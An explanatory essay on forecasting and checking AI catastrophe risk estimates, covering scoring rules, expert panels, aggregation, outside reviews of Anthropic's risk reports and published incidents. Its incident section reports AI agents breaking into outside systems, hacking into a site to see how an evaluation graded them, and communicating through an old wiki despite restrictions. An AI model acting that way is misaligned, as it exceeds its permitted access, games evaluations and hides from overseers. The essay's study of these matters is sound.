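A forecasting tournament can't reward people for being right if nobody will ever learn the answer. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed instead dividing forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work carefully and honestly, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer.

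They tested the idea in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people ten questions whose answers could be checked at the end of the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One randomly chosen group competed for $100 prizes by trying to come closest to what happened. A second group competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third was entered in a draw for the prizes. On a scale where lower scores are better, the median was −0.53 for the group that predicted outcomes, −0.52 for the group that predicted the superforecasters' forecasts, and −0.34 for the group in the draw. On a second measure, which covered the whole range each person thought possible, the group that predicted outcomes did slightly better than the group that predicted the superforecasters' forecasts. Seventeen superforecasters who answered the same questions had a median of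 −0.87.

Karger and colleagues then used reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers can't be checked. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 pandemic policies or sets of policies would affect American deaths, and largely agreed. Their agreement shows that the method gives stable answers, but those answers could still be wrong. Even so, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends adding reciprocal scoring to ordinary scoring for long-range risks.

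The method has three weaknesses that matter for AI developers. First, it can reward people for hiding their beliefs. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π. The answer that suits the forecaster best is

(α × own estimate + π × the answer expected from others) / (α + π).

Suppose an engineer privately puts a risk at 10% and expects the others to say 1%, and the prize for matching their answers matters three times as much to the engineer as being right. The engineer's best answer is then (10% + 3 × 1%) / 4 = 3.25%. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people with strong forecasting records, whom nobody would expect to be biased. That works less well for a catastrophe, because nobody has a record of forecasting one.

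Second, the method cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. If all developers on both teams trust their field's safeguards too much, each will correctly predict that the others do too, and the prizes will go to people who repeat the error.

Third, forecasters earn less if they use information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 members has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But large teams do not help with a confidential safety test, which outsiders have no chance of finding. An employee who has seen an alarming result would still earn more by leaving it out of their forecast.

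Reciprocal scoring would be safer if used for a second question. Developers could first give their own estimates without a prize, then compete to predict the median answer of a group of outsiders. Among developers who say 1%, those who expect outsiders to say 8% know about the disagreement and can explain it, while those who expect outsiders to say 1% too may not have noticed it.

### A procedure from start to finish

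Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol for problems on which data are scarce, such as threats to wildlife. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. They tested it in the same forecasting tournament, where people's estimates tended to improve after discussion. A panel on AI risk could follow it like this:

1. **Prepare.** The organiser writes the questions, sends every panellist the same background reading and gives each one a code name. The organiser also chooses the formula for combining the answers now, before anyone can see which formula would give the most convenient result.
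2. **Investigate.** Panellists work alone. They name similar past cases and write down reasons why the event might and might not happen. For each question they then give the lowest probability they find plausible, the highest, and finally their best estimate. Starting with the extremes makes them consider evidence on both sides before they commit to a number.
3. **Discuss.** The organiser shows everyone the estimates under the code names. The group talks through the reasons for the highest and lowest ones and checks that everyone understood the question in the same way. Nobody has to agree.
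4. **Estimate.** Each panellist privately gives a second set of three numbers.
5. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second best estimates with the chosen formula, and publishes the first round too.

First-round estimates help reveal whether a sense of safety has spread through a group. If junior engineers start at 8% and move to 2% after a senior colleague explains the safeguards, they may have learned something, or they may have deferred. Readers who see only the 2% won't know the estimate changed, so they can't ask which happened.

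Everyone should also answer in similar circumstances. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe two small experiments in which students in a happy mood rated the average student's risks higher than students in a neutral mood did, but rated their own risks about the same. In one of the experiments, students in a sad mood rated their own risks clearly higher. If an organiser questions developers at a launch party and the public after a week of bad news, differences between their answers could come from mood.

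The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* resembles IDEA in that the AI experts answered anonymously and saw one another's reasons. They didn't talk to one another, but saw written comments and charts of the ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three monthly rounds. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, which shows uncertainty better than a single number. In later rounds, the survey filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but may have discouraged people from changing their minds.

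The largest difference is that every panellist answers every question under IDEA, whereas experts in the Delphi study rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Specialists probably know more, but the researchers concede that specialists may also be especially worried about their own subject. All the experts then chose their top three concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 by those choices but twentieth by the specialists' severity ratings. The two questions were different, so the gap may not reflect a disagreement between specialists and others, and the design gives no direct way to check.

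### Choosing the panel

How people join a panel can affect its estimates as much as the questions do. The Delphi researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks and a self-nomination form. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. In that case, the panel could have overestimated the risks even if some members felt too safe.

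A panel meant to detect overconfidence among developers needs outsiders who would not share it. The organiser should report the two groups' answers separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, because a pooled median depends on how many people come from each group. If 30 developers all say 2% and 10 outsiders all say 10%, the pooled median is 2%. With 10 developers and 30 outsiders giving the same answers, it is 10%.

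The panel should also include people the harm would reach first, such as hospital managers for a cyberattack on health care, or call-centre workers for job losses. Exposed people may overestimate the danger, as Americans did after the September 11 attacks. But they know how their workplaces cope when a system fails, and can name routes to harm that a developer would not think of. They are most useful in the investigation step, where everyone can use that knowledge to make their estimates.

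Panellists need anonymity, but the organiser needs to record their employers to test whether company staff give lower risk estimates or rate their own employer as safest. In a small field, a job title and an employer may identify a person, so an organisation outside the industry could keep the names and publish results only for groups of at least ten people. Anonymity removes the pressure to give acceptable answers, but it doesn't correct a sincere belief that one's own system is safe.

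Organisers should not choose panellists by asking people whether they can be objective. In a study by Heerma van Voss and colleagues, analysts and students rated themselves as less biased than the average person, but their self-ratings had no detectable relation to how much confirmation bias they showed.

### What debate between the two sides achieved

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The 11 worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31.

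The two groups' forecasts hardly moved. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. Many participants did not attribute even this change to the arguments.

Each group in the project could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried). They disagreed about how soon after that AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The last is a belief about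 control, but nobody asked participants how safe they felt.

The groups' estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried. So part of the dispute was about timing. The median sceptic expected that AI would replace people in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

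The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. But learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Debate is therefore more useful for locating a disagreement than for resolving it. The exercise would be worth repeating with AI developers on one side, since the 2023 groups were mainly superforecasters and worried experts.

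### Combining the estimates

Suppose that after the second round five panellists put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The median, the middle value, is 5%. The arithmetic mean is 48% / 5 = 9.6%.

A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. Multiplying the five odds (1/99, 2/98, 5/95, 10/90 and 30/70) and taking the fifth root gives 0.0553, which converts to a probability of 0.0553 / 1.0553, or about 5.2%. This is the same as averaging the log-odds. The table shows how the three results change when one panellist gives a more extreme answer.

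| Panel's estimates | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% | 5% | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 5% | 6.6% | 15.6% |
| 0.001%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% | 5% | 1.4% | 9.4% |

The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the most worried panellist, and the geometric mean of odds depends heavily on the least worried one. If anybody answers 0%, the geometric mean is 0% whatever the others say, so one developer who feels completely safe could determine the result. The median resists both extremes, but it would still be 5% if the two highest estimates were both 90%.

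Whether to use the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds depends on why the panellists disagree. If one of the five probably understands the problem but nobody can tell which, each estimate has a one in five chance of being the right one, and the arithmetic mean is correct. If all five have similar evidence and make separate errors in reading it, the geometric mean of odds is more sensible. The first description seems closer for AI catastrophe, where people have quite different pictures of the future. Because that is a judgement, an organiser should publish every estimate, without names, so that readers can combine them in other ways.

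How studies combine answers also affects comparisons between them. The Delphi study reports means, and its experts gave dangerous AI capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, which a few very worried people cannot raise much. Even with the same questions and experts, the Delphi figures would probably be lower if reported as medians.

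An organiser can also give more weight to panellists with better records, but only after scoring them on questions whose answers are known. No formula for combining answers corrects a bias that the whole panel shares. If feeling safe had halved the odds that each of the five panellists gave, their answers would be about 0.5%, 1%, 2.6%, 5.3% and 17.6%. The median would fall to 2.6%, the geometric mean of odds to 2.7% and the arithmetic mean to 5.4%, and the panellists would seem to disagree about as much as before.

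## Checking estimates against outcomes and outside review

To find a bias that a whole panel shares, an organiser needs something from outside the panel, such as a record of what happened or a reviewer who doesn't work for the developer.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a penalty, and some rules reward dishonest forecasts. One simple rule counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the distance between that number and the forecast. Suppose an engineer thinks a safeguard has a 5% chance of failing this year. If they say 5%, they should expect a penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. If they say 0%, they should expect only 0.05. Under this rule, anyone who thinks a failure is unlikely gets the lowest expected penalty by forecasting 0%.

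A scoring rule is proper if people expect the smallest penalty when they state what they believe. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, achieves this by squaring the distance. For someone who believes *p* and says *r*, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The answer affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the person gave to the actual outcome. It separates forecasts of rare events more sharply than the Brier score does. If a disaster happens, people who gave it 1% and 5% receive similar Brier penalties, 0.98 and 0.90, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.61 and 3.00. If it doesn't happen, their logarithmic penalties are 0.01 and 0.05. Someone who gave it 0% receives an infinite logarithmic penalty if it happens.

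### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose the true chance of some kind of incident is 5%, and one developer always estimates 1% while another always estimates 5%. The first developer's average log loss, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, is 0.240 nats (natural-logarithm units) per event. The second's is 0.199, a difference of 0.041. Over independent events, these differences add up to the natural logarithm of the odds favouring one forecaster over the other. Odds of 20 to 1 need a total of ln(20), or about 3.0, so it takes about 73 events to reach them.

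Even 73 events can mislead, because that number is an average. If four of the 73 incidents happen, the record favours the 5% forecaster by about 36 to 1. If three happen, the ratio is only 7 to 1, and three or fewer will happen about half the time. There is also a 2% chance that none happens, in which case the record favours the wrong forecaster by 20 to 1.

The number needed depends on how common the event is.

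| The two forecasts | True chance | Independent events needed, on average, for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 50% | 14 |
| 1% and 5% | 5% | 73 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 1% | 213 |

A large AI company could collect 73 outcomes fairly quickly by forecasting small events, such as whether outside testers will get past a particular safeguard within a month. Extinction can provide at most one outcome. If the century ends without it, the odds shift toward the forecaster who said 1%, and away from the one who said 5%, by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should then favour the 1% forecaster by 51% to 49%.

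Small incidents can show whether developers trust their safeguards too much. Developers who do have probably made the same mistake in estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Accurate forecasts of small incidents are weaker evidence that a developer's catastrophe estimate is sound, because a more capable system might fail in a new way.

### Weighting experts by their record

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke, then a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, described a way to turn such a record into weights. The organiser mixes the real questions with "seed" questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 seed questions, the truth should fall below the low figure about once,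 between the low and middle figures about nine times, between the middle and high figures about nine times, and above the high figure about once.

The expert's calibration score is the probability that someone whose ranges were sound would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose the seed questions are about how many times outside testers will get past various safeguards. A developer scores about 0.001 if the true number is above their high figure on six questions, in their upper middle range on nine, in their lower middle range on five and never below their low figure. An expert with the ideal pattern scores 1.

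A second score measures how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can avoid surprises by giving very wide ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. In practice, calibration affects the weight much more than narrowness does. Even if the developer's ranges were two and a half times as informative as the other expert's, the developer would get only about 0.3% of the weight.

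The calibration score doesn't show whether an expert expected too many failures or too few. An expert who expected too many, and whose low figure was too high on six questions, would get the same 0.001. A researcher who suspects that developers feel too safe must therefore also count how many misses fall on each side. If every developer on the panel trusts the same faulty safeguard, the method has no good expert to give more weight to, but the organiser will at least see that all the scores are low. Reciprocal scoring would not reveal this.

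Seed questions, which test experts against known answers, have to resemble the question being studied, as small incidents do when they are used for scoring. Good seed questions are easy to write for a cyberattack that costs $100 million, but it isn't clear what would count as resembling human extinction.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament with the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions. Both superforecasters and subject experts had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

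| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

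Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, because the experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the climate questions. Renewable hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. In both fields the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, so a higher forecast from an expert is not a reliable sign of better judgement.

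Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend formula either. The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term catastrophic risk were all close to zero. Neither group's record helps settle whether the risk of extinction is nearer the superforecasters' figure or the experts'.

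AI researchers have made similar mistakes about capability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey, asked when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do them within a year if it chose to. Respondents expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel by the mid-2030s and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, roughly 20 years after that. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Because the respondents gave probabilities, an early proof doesn't refute them outright, but the middle of their forecast was decades late.

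Researchers who underestimated AI's abilities have not necessarily underestimated its dangers. For an ability to cause harm, someone has to misuse the system or lose control of it, and the defences have to fail. A researcher can greatly underestimate AI's abilities and still overestimate the chance of those further steps. If anything, the tournament's record suggests that forecasters overestimated the chance of dramatic events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the no-change formula did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen.

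A risk estimate that relied on a mistaken capability forecast should still change. A developer who gave a low figure because such a proof seemed 25 years away no longer has that reason and should be asked for another. The proof has little bearing on a low estimate based on the belief that safeguards work.

### What an outside reviewer can confirm

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's estimates of the risk from its own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as low. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment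 exists. The company's previous report had called the risk "very low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave little credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

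Two people can agree on a low risk estimate for different reasons and then disagree sharply about the next model. In the invented figures below, each risk is the product of three probabilities: that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, that it is misaligned in a way that would lead to one, and that the safeguards fail.

| | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk | Risk if the next model is 80% likely to be capable |
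|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | 5% | 30% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Reviewer | 2% | 30% | 50% | 0.3% | 12% |

The reviewer agreed with the developer's total risk estimate of 0.3% but rejected most of the basis for it, so the matching totals do not confirm the developer's judgement.

Jurkovic and colleagues also worked under tight limits. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could redact it or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a reviewer who reads only the developer's account can more easily find gaps in the argument than facts the developer missed.

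In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and cited a survey about how people used the models. METR (2026) replied in a May review that the survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

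By November METR had much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the public still has to take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

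The private and public versions of an estimate can also differ in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

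These reviews fit the suspicion that developers trust their own control too much, since METR's doubts in October were largely about monitoring and safeguards. But METR examined arguments and evidence, and nobody examined how safe the staff felt. A company that wants to release its models has a reason to present its safeguards favorably whether or not its staff feel safe.

### Published incidents as test questions

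Developers now publish cases in which their own systems misbehaved, and these could supply many of the outcomes needed to score risk estimates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

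Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three of these incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A forecast of three incidents would have looked exactly right until August. Published counts are minimums, so it is better to score a forecast after a wider search.

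All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are far from independent. OpenAI's cases are more varied. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October.

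Developers will already have heard of the famous cases, so anyone testing their estimates should ask about incidents that are not yet known. Before a company scans its transcripts, its staff and outsiders could each estimate how many incidents of a given severity the scan will find. Staff could also estimate how long a fault in a safeguard will go unnoticed. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months.

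Whoever runs the test should also write down beforehand what an incident would mean, because developers can explain one away afterwards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. The misconfiguration explained how the models reached the internet, but not why they broke into systems once they were there.

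### What to do with a developer's low estimate

If a developer tells an official, a journalist or an investor that their system has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, that person could check the estimate as follows.

1. **Ask what the figure covers.** It needs an event, an end date and a list of the models it applies to. Ask for the unrounded estimate and the range around it, and whether an internal version gives anything different.
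2. **Ask for the parts.** A figure of 0.2% might come from a 4% chance that a system attempts something catastrophic and a 5% chance that the safeguards miss it. A developer who cannot break the figure down may be reporting a feeling.
3. **Ask how the developer tested the safeguards.** If they really miss 5% of attempts, a run of 59 tests without a miss would happen less than 5% of the time, so such a run is decent support for the 5% figure. A claim that they miss only 1% needs about 299 clean tests. The tests also have to resemble what a capable system would try.
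4. **Ask for a scored record.** It should cover forecasts of nearer events that the developer made before knowing the results. Compare it with a simple formula, such as assuming that next year will have as many incidents as this year. A developer who can't beat that has shown no special foresight.
5. **Compare the parts with other people's.** The most useful comparisons are with outside reviewers who saw the same evidence, and with the staff who ran the safety tests. If several companies could have released such a system and only this one chose to, its estimate is probably on the low side for that reason alone.
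6. **Change only the part that a check has contradicted.** If the safeguards missed 12 of 60 planted attempts, replace the 5% with 20%. The total becomes 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.8%, and the 4% stays as it was.
7. **Otherwise leave the estimate alone.** That applies when the tests support the parts, the record is good and informed outsiders give similar figures. It also applies when the only argument for a higher number is that the developer seems relaxed or has a stake in the company. Nobody has measured how far feeling safe lowers a developer's estimate, so any multiplier would be a guess, and it would penalise developers whose low figure is right.
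8. **Set a date to ask again.** If the estimate depends on what the current model cannot do, it lapses when the next model arrives.
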